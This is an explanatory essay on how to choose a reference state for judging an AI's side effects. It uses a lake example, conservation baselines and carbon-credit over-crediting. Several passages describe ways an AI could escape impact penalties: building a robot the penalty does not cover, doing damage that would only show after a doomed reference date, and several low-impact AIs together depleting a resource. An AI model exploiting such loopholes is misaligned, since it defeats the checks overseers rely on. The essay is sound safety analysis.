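# Choosing the reference state for judging whether an AI has left the world alone

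## Why does leaving the world alone need a reference state?

A reference state, or baseline, is the state or course of the world that people compare the actual world with to judge whether something has interfered with it. Conservationists need one to tell whether a nature reserve does any good. Since the mid-2010s, some AI safety researchers have needed one too, because they want AI systems that finish a task and otherwise leave the world or nature as it would have been. They call the unwanted changes side effects. The standard example is a robot that breaks a vase while carrying a box across a room.

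Nobody can check whether an AI left the world alone without specifying a world to compare with, because every action changes the world a little and the world also changes on its own. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) describe a low-impact action as one that made little difference compared with what would otherwise have happened. They argue that to judge this, an AI needs a default world for comparison, a way of measuring the difference, and a model that predicts what its action will do.

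Conservation has the same difficulty. Mongabay's *measuring what works in conservation* (2026) gives the example of a forest inside a reserve, which may still be standing because the reserve protects it or because it is far from any road or market. Counting trees every year can't distinguish these explanations, because it doesn't show what would have happened without the reserve. A common definition of harm relies on the same kind of comparison. On the "counterfactual comparative" account, which *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies to AI, a decision harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off without it. The same decision can therefore count as a harm or a benefit, depending on which alternative it is compared with.

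### Four candidates, and two kinds of reference

People who want an AI to leave the world alone usually have one of four reference states in mind. The never-deployed reference is the world as it would have been if nobody had switched the AI on, or if the AI had never acted. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) calls this the most natural alternative and builds its proposal on it. The deployment-day reference is the world as it was when the owner put the AI to work (technical papers call it the starting state). The historical-nature reference is nature as it was, or as people think it was, before industry or before humans. The natural-course reference is what would happen if events ran their natural course, where "natural" may mean free of human influence or merely normal.

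Some of these references are fixed states and some are courses of events. A lake as it was in 1800 is a fixed state, while the lake as it would have developed since then if nobody had dammed its river is a course of events. By now that lake would have silted up a little, lost some species and gained others. The deployment-day reference is always a fixed state, and the never-deployed reference is always a course of events. Historical nature can be either, depending on whether it means nature at a past date or nature as it would have developed since.

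Restoration ecologists have met this ambiguity in their own vocabulary. Gann, McDonald and colleagues (2019), in *International Principles and Standards for the Practice of Ecological Restoration*, warn that their field uses "baseline" in two very different ways, for the condition of a site when restoration work begins and for the ecosystem before anyone degraded it. Two people can agree that a marsh is "back at baseline" and mean a ruin and a paradise. As their own target they take roughly the condition the site would be in had the degradation not occurred. That need not be the historic state, and they caution against using it to hold an ecosystem at one point in time. (Gann, McDonald and colleagues (2026) have since revised the document in a third edition.)

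The choice of reference state can determine whether the same outcome counts as a loss or a gain. In *Importance of Baseline Specification in Evaluating Conservation Interventions*, Bull, Gordon and colleagues (2014) modelled schemes in which a developer who destroys habitat must create as much elsewhere. In a region where wildlife was already declining, the scheme produced a net loss compared with the starting level, but a net gain compared with what would have happened without any development. In a recovering region, the results were reversed. Within each region, the wildlife was the same in both comparisons. The model favours the scheme by assuming that new habitat appears at once, but a more realistic simulation of declining grassland around Melbourne also showed a loss by the first comparison and a gain by the second after about thirty years.

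The bottle palm of Round Island, Mauritius, which goats and rabbits had nearly grazed away, is a real example on a smaller scale. *Building robust, practicable counterfactuals and scenarios* (Grace, Akçakaya and colleagues, 2021) rated the palm "Present" both in 1957, when protection began, and in 2019, so six decades of work had changed nothing relative to the fixed state. But the count had fallen from 87 plants in 1975 to 26 in 1986, the year the last rabbits went, and if that trend had continued, less than one plant would have been left by 2019. Compared with the course without conservation, people had kept the palm from disappearing from the island.

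Someone who has settled on a fixed state still has to pick a date. Bull and colleagues point out that about three quarters of the Aral Sea has turned from salt lake to scrubland over recent decades, so a conservation project there would have very different goals with a 1960 reference than with a 2000 one.

### From a comparison to a number

AI safety researchers turn the comparison into a penalty. Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form, which in words is:

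total reward = task reward − penalty weight × deviation from the reference

The task reward stands for the job the owner wants done. The deviation is the gap between the actual world and the reference, and the deviation measure is the rule that turns this gap into a number. The penalty weight sets how heavily the gap counts against success at the job. Armstrong and Levinstein had written the same thing as U = u − μR, but as a precaution they cap the task reward and leave the penalty uncapped, so that no amount of success can outweigh an enormous impact.

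Two household examples from Krakovna and colleagues show what the weight is for. A robot crossing a room can avoid breaking a vase by taking a slightly longer route, but a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. Both breakages are irreversible, so a ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette too. A suitable weight makes the penalty for breaking the vase larger than the reward for saving time, and the penalty for breaking the eggs smaller than the reward for making the omelette. Finding that weight is hard. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, observe that it also has to convert units, such as tonnes of waste into units of task reward. They add that designers who start with a high weight and lower it step by step may go straight from an AI that does nothing to one that does damage.

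The reference state and the deviation measure are separate choices, and a good choice of one does not fix a bad choice of the other. For example, suppose the measure depends only on whether the AI could still get back to the reference state. Any irreversible change then incurs the maximum penalty, so once the robot has broken one vase, it can break ninety-nine more without further penalty. The measure has this fault whichever reference state is used.

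Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant with the same trouble. The reference state is clear, since it is the world with the plant idle, and the measure is the mass of waste the plant releases. An AI running the plant then has reason to prefer a reaction that yields a small amount of poison to one that yields a larger amount of harmless oxygen. Adjusting the weight on this measure does not help, because a high weight shuts the plant down and a low one still allows the poison. What the measure covers matters as much as its units. Bull and colleagues assessed a compensation scheme in Melbourne against a fixed starting level. The scheme showed a net gain after about twenty years when they counted only the sites that developers had built on or set aside as compensation, but a net loss when they counted the whole region.

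### A lake with five numbers

Suppose a lake held 100 units of fish before people came to its shores, and 80 before industry arrived. On the day the regional authority puts an AI in charge of water and power, the lake holds 50 and the stock is falling. Without the AI, it would hold 30 units after ten years. The AI runs the dams, pumps and turbines for those ten years, and at the end the lake holds 45.

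The simplest deviation measure is the difference in stock, up or down. It gives these results:

| Reference | Stock in the reference | Deviation if the AI acts (stock 45) | Deviation if the AI does nothing (stock 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-deployed | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Deployment-day | 50 | 5 | 20 |
| Pre-industrial nature | 80 | 35 | 50 |
| Pre-human nature | 100 | 55 | 70 |

The table has no row for the natural-course reference because filling it in requires first deciding what counts as natural, including whether the town's fishing does. Under the other references, the same ten years of management count as a deviation of either 5 or 55, depending on which reference is used. An owner who could choose the reference afterwards would choose deployment day.

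The last column is more informative because it applies a test that works for any standard of leaving the world alone, which is whether an AI that does nothing satisfies it perfectly. Only the never-deployed reference passes this do-nothing test. Under each of the deployment-day, pre-industrial and pre-human references, an AI that takes over the region's rivers counts as interfering 15 units less than one that never touches them.

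A heavier penalty weight doesn't reliably fix this, because its effect depends on the reference state. Suppose that supplying water and power earns a task reward of 40 and idleness earns nothing. Under the never-deployed reference, acting scores 40 minus 15 times the weight and idleness scores zero, so any weight above about 2.7 makes idleness the better choice. Under the deployment-day reference, acting scores 40 minus 5 times the weight, while idleness scores minus 20 times the weight. Acting wins at every weight, and its lead grows as the weight goes up, so an owner who raises the weight out of caution gives the AI a stronger reason to manage the lake. That reason remains even if the task reward is zero, which makes it what researchers call an interference incentive, a reason to depart from doing nothing when no task requires it.

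The problem comes from comparing a changing world with a fixed state. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalties based on the starting state work well where the AI is the only source of change. If nobody else fished or polluted the lake, and the stock stayed at 50 by itself, the deployment-day reference would pass the test too. Changing the deviation measure helps only partly. If only losses of fish counted, the AI's deviation of 15 under the never-deployed reference would drop to 0, since 45 is more than 30, and its rescue of the fish would no longer count against it, but the other three rows would not change.

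A standard can pass the do-nothing test without being good. Under the never-deployed reference, an AI that does nothing while the stock falls to 30 gets a perfect score. Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), accepts this in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, explaining that the reference represents what happens by default, which may differ from what should happen. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes a related distinction between a reference for measuring impact, which side-effects researchers use, and one for judging how well an AI performs. In some jobs, doing nothing is itself disastrous. Lindner and colleagues point out that if an AI driving a car on a motorway does nothing, the car will probably crash.

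Someone also has to decide which action counts as doing nothing, known as the null action. An AI that already controls the sluice gates could leave them where they are, repeat yesterday's schedule or hand the controls back to the staff, and each choice might affect the fish differently. The table assumes that whichever null action the owner picks leads to the same stock of 30 as never switching the AI on. In practice, an operator could abuse the choice. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a scheme for pricing AI agents' side effects, therefore writes the null action into the contract, so that an operator cannot see the price first and then choose a default that makes the side effects look smaller.

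### What the comparison is for

Bull and colleagues call the choice of reference "ultimately a value judgment". That seems right, but people can say more about the judgment once they know what the comparison is for, and they want it for at least four different purposes.

One is to assign responsibility. Vika argues that if nobody deploys an AI and someone dies in the meantime, the death isn't part of the AI's impact. By this reasoning, the AI at the lake is responsible for 15 extra units of fish, and an idle AI would not be responsible for the fall from 50 to 30.

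A second purpose is to preserve what exists. Lindner and colleagues, following earlier work by Rohin Shah and others, assume that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large change to the present state would probably make things worse. They offer this as a coarse approximation, which is reasonable for a kitchen but less so for a lake that has lost half its fish.

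People who want to restore what was lost will not care much whether the stock is 45 or 50, since both are far below 80. Their aim also fits poorly with the phrase "leaving alone", because an AI serving it would have a lot to do. Gann and colleagues say that degraded ecosystems often need substantial intervention before they can recover.

Others want to respect processes that nobody directs. The paper *Finding space for rewilding* contrasts traditional restoration, which prescribes fixed ecological endpoints, with rewilding, which sets no target in advance for how the landscape should look or which species it should hold. No number in the table is right for people with this purpose. To them, a stock of 45 that an AI keeps steady by operating the sluice gates could be worse than a higher or lower stock that nobody chose.

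## What if the reference is the world in which the AI was never switched on?

The never-deployed reference suits people who want to assign responsibility, because everything in it would have happened without the AI. But once an owner has switched the AI on, nobody can observe the world in which it stayed off. People can only guess at that world, and to guess well they first have to specify exactly which world they mean.

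### A switch that might fail

Armstrong and Levinstein make the question precise by specifying how the AI is turned on. The signal runs along a wire through a noisy environment, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and not-X is the event that it fails. The probability of X should be close to 1, since the builders want to use their AI, but it can't be exactly 1. A probability conditional on something impossible is undefined, so an AI that was certain of being on could attach any future to the world without it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) runs into the same difficulty with the related idea of asking an AI what would happen if its output had no influence (because somebody deleted it immediately, say). If that scenario contradicts the AI's training data, any answer could pass as valid.

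The gas also serves roughly the same purpose as a coin toss in a drug trial. If owners only switched on their AIs in good years, worlds with a running AI would look better for reasons unrelated to the AI. A random failure removes most of that problem.

The AI then forecasts the future twice, once given X and once given not-X, and compares the forecasts. It can't compare them atom by atom. An exact description of a world includes whether the AI is running, so every exact world has zero probability in one forecast or the other. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore sort worlds into cells by the values of millions or billions of measured variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds that agree on all the variables share a cell, V. The penalty is the largest difference in probability that any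 cell shows:

R = max |P(V|X) − P(V|not-X)|

The single variable in this example is whether the lake's fish stock ends above 40. If the chance of that is 10% without the AI and 90% with it, R is 0.8. If the chance is 10% either way, R is zero.

The variables don't have to matter to anyone or be carefully defined. "The closing figures in Shanghai" can be whatever data arrives on a particular wire. The hope is that an AI can't gain much power without disturbing some of them. The designers have to leave out any variable tied too closely to whether the AI is switched on, such as its electricity use. They also seal the AI in a box so that nobody can see whether it is running, which keeps people's reactions to its mere existence out of the comparison. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an extremely powerful AI might take control of the world and then set every variable to its expected value,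 so the penalty has to keep the AI from starting to take control.

Taking the maximum can miss a large change that is spread over many cells. If an AI steered the world into one particular cell, R would be close to 1. But suppose that the probability is spread evenly over a million cells without the AI, and evenly over a million entirely different cells with it. No cell's probability changes by more than one in a million, so R is one in a million, even though none of the futures possible without the AI can now happen. Adding up the differences over all the cells would catch the shift. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that "softer" versions of the maximum could work, but they don't develop one.

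They use a story about an election to explain why they compare probabilities instead of single histories. On the morning of a very close vote, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter and serves apricots instead of biscuits. Partly because of the apricots, the voter picks Alice over Bob, and Alice wins by that vote. Anyone who compared the two histories would conclude that the AI had changed the government. But nobody could have predicted the effect of the apricots, so Alice's chances before breakfast were about the same whether or not the AI was on, and R is close to zero. That seems right, since many trifles could have swung an election that close.

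The argument depends on the AI being unable to predict the voter. Lindner and colleagues point out that as an AI gets better at foreseeing the detailed consequences of its actions, more of those consequences count against it, until it has reason not to act at all. An AI that forecasts badly is therefore allowed to do more, which is one reason it matters who does the forecasting.

### Harms it excuses and rescues it forbids

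Under this standard, an AI incurs no penalty for letting a disaster happen if it would have happened without the AI. Whether that is acceptable depends on what people were entitled to expect from the AI. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022), which defines harm mathematically, discusses a woman who doesn't give a man a set of golf clubs. Ordinarily she has merely failed to benefit him. But if she is the clerk in a golf shop and he has already paid, she has harmed him, because the natural comparison is now with the world in which she hands them over. The never-deployed reference always treats the AI as a passer-by, even if its owner bought it to protect the lake. The owner can include that duty in the task reward, but the penalty then discourages the AI from fulfilling it.

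Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an asteroid on course for Earth. In the reference world, it hits. Deflecting it with a laser would make about as large a difference as anything could, so a low-impact AI won't do it. Lowering the penalty weight until the AI chooses to deflect the asteroid is a poor remedy, because a penalty that low would also permit nearly any other change.

Designers could exempt particular things from the penalty. If they exempt the AI's message to its owner, the penalty blocks every other route of influence, although the message itself can still be dangerous. A subtler version exempts a result. Suppose the AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, and a random pick would replace its advice if it were off. The designers then compare only worlds in which the chosen stock beat all the others. Without the AI, such a world has a one in a thousand chance, so it's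 unusual but not bizarre. The AI's job is to make that result likely while leaving the rest of the world as it would be after a lucky pick.

Their most ingenious workaround uses two AIs. One calculates the laser's horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each evaluates its actions only in worlds where the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses because it lacks the other coordinate, so supplying the correct one changes almost nothing and earns the task reward. Both AIs therefore supply correct coordinates, and because both are in fact on, the laser hits the asteroid.

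This has serious limits, several of which Armstrong found himself. The AIs mustn't be able to see each other. Two robots walking around the same site would each have to act as if the other were off while watching it move, and their behaviour would become undefined. Armstrong's blog post *High impact from low impact continued* describes what he calls a critical flaw. An AI could build a robot that supplies the right coordinate if the other AI is off and does something else if it is on. The penalty covers only the worlds where the other AI is off, so nothing restrains the robot in the real world, where the other AI is on.

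He tried to repair this in *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* by making the AI define the robot's goals only in terms of events whose probability shifts by less than a factor of 100 when the other AI is switched on. A reader replied that a hundredfold rise in the chance of nuclear war would hardly be safe. Armstrong wrote in the post that he wasn't sure the idea was sound. In the comments on *Link paper on reduced impact ideas*, another reader doubted that even a correct coordinate is harmless, because an AI that has to work out the physics might find a coordinate that influences the world in a way its designers hadn't thought of.

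The most far-reaching objection came from a reader of the original post, *High impact from low impact*. If everyone in the reference world dies when the asteroid lands, then any harm that would surface only after that date doesn't count against the AI. The reader's example is an AI that starts a Ponzi scheme to buy computing hardware and sells only to people who wouldn't want their money back before the asteroid lands. The objection applies wherever the reference world is doomed, even with only one AI, and in milder form to the lake. If the fish would all be gone in twenty years without the AI, the AI could poison the spawning grounds slowly enough that the damage wouldn't count against it.

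### Never built, built but off, on but idle

"The world without the AI" can mean that nobody built it, that somebody built it but the switch failed, or that it is running and does nothing. With Armstrong and Levinstein's wire, the reference is the world in which the AI exists but is off. Later researchers mostly use a world in which the AI is on but idle, because it's easy to give a simulated agent an action that does nothing. Naiff and Goel suggest an empty string as the equivalent for an AI that writes text. Lindner and colleagues note that an idle AI isn't quite the same reference, because its mere presence can influence its surroundings.

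The earlier figure of 30 for the lake assumed that all these worlds turn out alike. Suppose instead that the authority retires its gatekeepers a month before the switch-on date, because it expects the AI to take over. The following numbers are invented, but the order is plausible:

| World without the AI | What happens at the dams | Final stock | Deviation if the AI leaves 45 | Deviation if the AI leaves 12 |
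|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never built | The gatekeepers stay | 30 | 15 | 18 |
| Built but off | The authority notices the failure and has to hire new staff | 20 | 25 | 8 |
| On but idle | The authority believes the AI is at work and hires nobody | 10 | 35 | 2 |

An AI that nearly empties the lake looks worst in the first row and almost blameless in the last. The difference comes entirely from what people did because they expected the AI. If the reference begins after they acted, their actions become part of the world the AI is supposed to leave alone.

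Another problem with the built-but-off world is that it still contains the builders, who will probably try again if the signal fails. The reference is then a world where the same AI starts a few minutes late, and R is close to zero however much the AI does. In *Humans get different counterfactuals*, Armstrong worries about this and about the opposite reaction, in which people see a one-in-a-billion event, decide that all their models must be wrong and behave erratically. He proposes sending the signal through an earlier stage that fails 1% of the time, and making sure people can't tell which stage has failed. If the second stage has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, then after a failure people will be about 99.99% confident that the first stage was to blame. A 1% chance is also large enough to plan for, so the builders could commit in advance to leaving the AI off.

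That disciplines the builders. It does nothing about a competitor who was about to switch on a similar system.

Starting the comparison earlier, before anyone expected anything, might avoid these difficulties, but side-effects researchers have found problems with that too. Their example is a driver whose conduct affects someone else on the road. Comparing with a world in which the driver falls asleep at the wheel is clearly wrong, so it seems better to compare with one in which the car never left the garage. But if everyone's car stays in the garage, the roads in the reference world are always empty, and traffic counts as affecting a motorist every day by preventing them from driving at 120 miles an hour. An AI that has been part of a region's life for twenty years is in much the same position as that traffic. In a simulated task, the comparison can start at the first step, but real deployments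 often have no obvious first step.

The choice of reference state can reverse a verdict of harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) describes an autonomous car that finds a stationary vehicle ahead of it on a highway and steers into the safety fence, injuring Bob. If the car had done nothing, the collision would have injured both drivers much more severely. The AI therefore spared Bob a worse injury compared with doing nothing on the highway, but it injured him compared with a world in which the car stayed in the garage.

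### Ten AIs on one lake

Now suppose that ten companies each run an AI on the lake, and that each AI lowers the final stock by 2. The authority allows each AI a deviation of 2. To test one of them, it compares the actual world with the world in which that AI was never switched on but the other nine still run. Without that AI the stock would end at 12, and with it the stock ends at 10, so it passes. The other nine pass in the same way, and the stock has gone from 30 to 10 without any of them breaking the rule.

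Armstrong and Levinstein saw that a series of low-impact AIs could add up to a large impact. They suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and what they produce. That might stop AIs from planning around one another, but it doesn't protect the lake, because an AI that ignores the other nine still compares 30 with 28 and passes. Indifference can even make the outcome worse. If the fish die out once the stock drops below 11, an AI that takes the others into account can see that taking its own 2 units would wipe them out, so it has reason to hold back, while an indifferent AI still compares 30 with 28.

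The pattern extends beyond the fish example. *Pandora's Toolbox* proves that two agents that never call a dangerous program when run alone can do so when run together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives a practical example in which someone splits a cyberattack into steps and hands them out to models that evaluators had individually judged safe.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment similar to the lake example. Four copies of the same language model shared an energy reserve that regrows like a fish stock, slowly when it is nearly empty or nearly full and fastest in between. They couldn't communicate, and each was told to keep its own electricity supply going. When the reserve could regrow fast enough to cover demand, the agents preserved it. When demand was 1.2 times the fastest possible regrowth, their early requests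 averaged 1.21 times that rate, and by rounds 5 to 7 the reserve had fallen below its most productive level. This happened with GPT, Gemini and Grok models. The researchers calculated that even selfish users could have sustained the reserve if they gave enough weight to later rounds. None of the agents had a penalty for impact, so the experiment doesn't test Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal, but it does show a depletion that nobody would find by checking the agents' answers one by one.

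The obvious reply is to judge the AIs together. If the reference is the world with all ten switched off, the joint deviation is 20, which makes the problem plain. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, built a system of this kind for robots that do no damage alone. In their warehouse example, any one robot can carry a large shelf down a narrow corridor, but several at once block the way for people. A central monitor calculates a penalty for what the robots do together. A second component divides the penalty, giving a larger share to robots that could have done more to reduce it by acting differently (carrying a smaller load, for instance). Each robot then plans again, taking its share into account. This reduced the side effects in simulations and with real robots, and only some of the robots had to change their plans.

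To divide the blame among several AIs, somebody has to monitor all the machines and already have a model of the side effects, which is easier in one company's warehouse than on a lake with ten owners. It also takes a lot of computing if the method considers every combination of participants, as the Shapley value from game theory does. Ten AIs have 1,024 combinations of on and off, and thirty have over a billion. Rustagi and Saisubramanian avoid this by varying only the features of the world that cause the side effect, one robot at a time.

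Even a perfect division wouldn't solve the problem of the lake. Splitting a joint deviation of 20 equally gives each AI 2, which is what it had before. The authority needs a limit on the total and a way of sharing it out. A total limit of 2 would leave each AI 0.2, and an eleventh company could arrive next year and ask for its share. The authority would then be running something like a fishing quota, and no AI could tell just from its own conduct whether it had left the lake alone.

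### "Someone else would have done it"

An AI with a ready substitute makes no difference to the outcome, whereas each of the ten AIs made a small one. Suppose two power companies each have an AI prepared to draw down the lake by 20 units, and either will do it if the other doesn't. If one AI takes the water, its reference world is the one in which it was never switched on and the other AI took the water instead. The stock ends at the same level in both worlds, so the deviation is zero.

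Philosophers call this the problem of preemption. In Richens and colleagues' version, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so simply comparing what happened with what would have happened without Alice's theft implies that she didn't harm him, which can't be right. Richens and colleagues instead hold Eve's conduct fixed at what she actually did, which was nothing. Bob would then have kept his clubs if Alice hadn't taken them, so the comparison shows that she harmed him.

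Applied to AI, this would mean holding competitors to what they really did, and the power company would lose its excuse. But the same move can condemn a rescuer. Richens and colleagues compare a thief who steals one dollar from Bob before a better thief can take two with a woman who shoots Bob painlessly because she can't otherwise stop Eve from torturing him to death. The two cases have the same causal structure. Most people would say that the thief harmed Bob and, at least according to the philosophers they cite, that the woman didn't. Richens and colleagues conclude that there are two legitimate measures, one of what an action does directly and one of everything that follows from it, and that anyone asking about harm has to choose between them. The same ambiguity arises when an AI shuts a sluice to keep out another company's poison. If the other company is held to what it did, and it released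 nothing because the sluice was shut, then the AI is judged only to have blocked a river.

Courts have dealt with the excuse in disputes over coal, where environmental reviews compare a project with the world in which it doesn't go ahead. In *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017), the Tenth Circuit held that the bureau's approval of coal leases in Wyoming's Powder River Basin broke federal environmental law. According to ELR's summary of the ruling, *Wildearth Guardians v. BLM* (2017), the bureau had argued that the same amount of coal would come from elsewhere if it refused, so total carbon emissions would hardly differ. E&E News' *Court spurns BLM's 'irrational' approach to climate review* reports that the judges faulted the bureau for having no hard data and for assuming either that less coal would not raise the price or that a higher price would not push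 any buyers towards other fuels.

The developer of a proposed coal mine at Whitehaven in Cumbria similarly claimed that every tonne it dug would replace a tonne from another mine. In 2024 the High Court in London quashed the planning permission, partly because it found the minister's treatment of substitution inconsistent and irrational (Landmark Chambers, *High Court quashes Whitehaven coal mine permission*). According to Burges Salmon's *Climate change litigation an analysis of the Whitehaven coal mine decision*, the minister had apparently thought he didn't need to decide whether the substitution would be perfect, which was a legal error.

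In both cases the judges faulted the reasoning behind the excuse, but left open whether a well-supported claim that someone else would have done the same thing could succeed. That should worry anyone who wants to use the never-deployed reference for AI, because an AI company with several close competitors might have good evidence for such a claim. Judging the competitors jointly addresses this better than demanding more evidence, because with both power companies' AIs off, the lake keeps its 20 units.

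### Making the world worse without the AI

An owner can also change the reference world itself, as the table of gatekeepers shows. If the authority lets its staff go before the switch-on date, the world in which the signal fails becomes a bad one, and the AI can do more damage without departing far from it. An owner who understood this would have a reason to encourage the staff to retire early, for example by offering free training courses for early retirement.

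Dependence that develops after the switch-on date doesn't change the original reference, since in a world without the AI nobody would have come to rely on it. A comparison with billions of variables might even count that dependence as a deviation, because the number of trained gatekeepers could be one of the variables. But the reference changes when the owner replaces the AI. If that happens after five years, "never switched on" for the new version means a world in which the old one has already displaced the control room staff. If nobody is left who can run the dams and the stock would fall to 10, the new version may leave it at 12 and stay within its limit of 2. Dependence also becomes part of the reference whenever the comparison restarts from the present, as it does under what Naiff and Goel call the future inaction baseline, which is what would happen if the AI stopped acting from now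 on. Since stopping suddenly does harm in jobs like driving on a motorway, an AI looks better under that baseline the more such jobs it has taken over.

Treating all the versions as one AI, with a reference from before the first version, closes this route but creates a different problem. The stock is 30 in that reference but would fall to 10 if the AI stopped now, so stopping counts as a deviation of 20 and the AI has a reason to keep running. Trying to restore the old arrangements could be worse because, as Naiff and Goel warn, people may have made decisions that depend on changes from long ago. The authority could avoid most of these problems by continuing to employ a few gatekeepers and having them run the dams for a month every year, but it would then be paying people for work it bought the AI to do.

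## Who works out what would have happened without the AI?

So far, everyone at the lake has known that it would hold 30 units of fish without the AI. In practice, somebody has to forecast that number, and how the AI is judged depends partly on who makes the forecast.

Suppose the lake would hold 30 units of fish without the AI and the authority allows a deviation of 5, but the owner's consultant shades the forecast down to 20. An AI that leaves 15 units now passes, even though the lake has only half the fish it would have had. Counting the fish later won't expose the consultant, because 15 units is consistent with either forecast. An AI that does nothing fails, because it leaves 30 units, which is 10 above the forecast. It would have to remove at least 5 units to pass. If only losses counted, the idle AI would pass, but so would an AI that removed 15 units.

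People who gain from the gap between a forecast and the outcome have a reason to bias the forecast. Carbon markets have paid for such gaps since the 2000s, and researchers have checked many of the forecasts.

### Selling the difference

A forest carbon credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the air by a project that protects trees. These projects are known as REDD+, short for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation. Verra, a non-governmental body and the biggest certifier, gives the example of a forest that would have released 50 tonnes without the project and releases 10 with it, which earns the project 40 credits. Satellites can check the 10 tonnes, but the 50 is a forecast. In the first generation of projects, the developer made this forecast, usually from past deforestation in a "reference area" that the developer had chosen. An outside auditor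 approved the forecast, which typically applied for ten years.

Each extra tonne in the forecast gave the developer another credit to sell. Buyers had little reason to object. Andreas Kontoleon, an economist quoted in the University of Cambridge's *Millions of carbon credits are generated by overestimating forest preservation*, points out that the large supply of credits kept prices low, so companies could cheaply claim to be net zero.

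West, Börner and colleagues (2020), in *Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon*, checked the forecasts of 12 projects. For each, they looked for a weighted mixture of other rural properties whose forest loss had matched the project area's before the project began. They then measured how much forest the mixture lost while the project was running. This technique, the synthetic control method, uses the past only to choose the comparison areas. They tested it by splitting the years before each project in two and checking whether a mixture fitted to the earlier years also matched the project area's forest loss in the later ones. It did so reasonably well for ten of the twelve.

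Only four projects consistently lost less forest than their mixtures, and only one of them, Maísa, did so by more than the chance differences among places without a project. Every developer who forecast deforestation by extrapolating from the past overestimated it.

The high forecasts don't prove dishonesty. Brazil cracked down on forest clearing after 2004, and clearing fell sharply across the Amazon until 2012, so forecasts based on earlier years were bound to be too high. The projects could then claim credit for what the government had achieved. Only the Suruí project, in an indigenous territory, forecast less deforestation than occurred in its comparison areas. Its developers had used a model built with local participation instead of a historical trend, but this was also one of the two cases where the synthetic control fitted badly.

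*Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) covers six countries. Government policy explains less of the gap there, because none of the six had a comparable national fall in deforestation. According to Inside Climate News' *Carbon Offsets to Reduce Deforestation Are Significantly Overestimating Their Impact*, only eight of 26 projects showed any evidence of reducing deforestation. The developers of the 18 projects with enough published data to count credits expected up to 89 million credits by 2020. The researchers could link 5.4 million of these, about 6%, to real reductions. West and colleagues suggest that developers misjudged the threat, that ten-year forecasts became outdated, and that some developers inflated their forecasts for money. They can't tell from their data how much each contributed.

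### The certifier's reply

Verra called both studies "patently unreliable". Its most serious objection is that the researchers matched the comparison areas on physical features such as slope and distance from towns, but left out forest type, farming practices and access to markets. If developers deliberately choose forests under threat, and the comparison forests are safer than they look, a successful project will seem to have achieved nothing.

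Verra also objected to any comparison with the credits that developers expected, since it issues credits only after a project has delivered. This is a fair point about the 89 million, because the eighteen projects had issued only 62 million by late 2021. But the number of credits is still the forecast loss minus the observed loss, and waiting to observe the loss doesn't improve the forecast.

*A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects* (2022), by Alejandro Guizar-Coutiño and others, compared 40 projects with matched patches of forest and found that deforestation was 47% lower in the project areas over the first five years. Verra responded more favorably to this paper than to the other studies. The result can be consistent with theirs, because a project can halve deforestation and still be credited with preventing far more than it did. Suppose a forest would lose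 0.4% of its trees a year without the project and loses 0.2% with it. If the developer had forecast a loss of 2%, the project gets credit for saving 1.8% a year, nine times the actual saving.

Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) have since tested Verra's main objection directly. In *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, they asked how strong a missing local factor would have to be to reconcile their estimates with the developers' claims. The 23 projects they could test had claimed 3.9 times as much avoided deforestation as the researchers estimated, and two projects made about half of those claims. Five projects needed no missing factor, because they had claimed too little. A missing factor as powerful as travel time to the nearest town, the strongest the researchers had measured, would account for five more. One three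 times as powerful would still leave six unexplained, and nobody has proposed a factor that strong. This answers the objection about as well as statistics can, but only for the projects with usable records.

Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026) made the broadest assessment, in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, by combining six evaluations of 44 projects. They found that 36 of the projects had slowed deforestation, but that the 44 together had issued 10.7 times as many credits as the evidence supports. Without the nine biggest issuers, the ratio falls to about 4.

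They also looked for the causes of the excess. One Peruvian project had a reference area right next to it, but loggers and farmers could reach the reference area more easily because it was on average about 14 hours' travel from a town, against more than 25 for the project. This kind of mismatch was typical across the 17 projects with mapped reference areas. Swinfield and colleagues attribute 57% of the excess to the choice of reference area and about 78% to the models that projected deforestation forward. These figures add up to more than 100% because differences between satellite maps partly offset the two effects, and the split is very uncertain. Developers could also choose among several approved methods, and for most projects a different method or different settings would have given a more believable forecast.

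### Accurate on average, and still wrong

Overpayment can happen even if the forecaster is honest and gets the average right. In American schemes for better forest management, the reference is often the regional average of carbon per hectare for that type of forest. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) describes research showing that the owners who signed up had already been logging less than average for decades. They could collect credits without changing anything, while owners who logged heavily had no reason to join.

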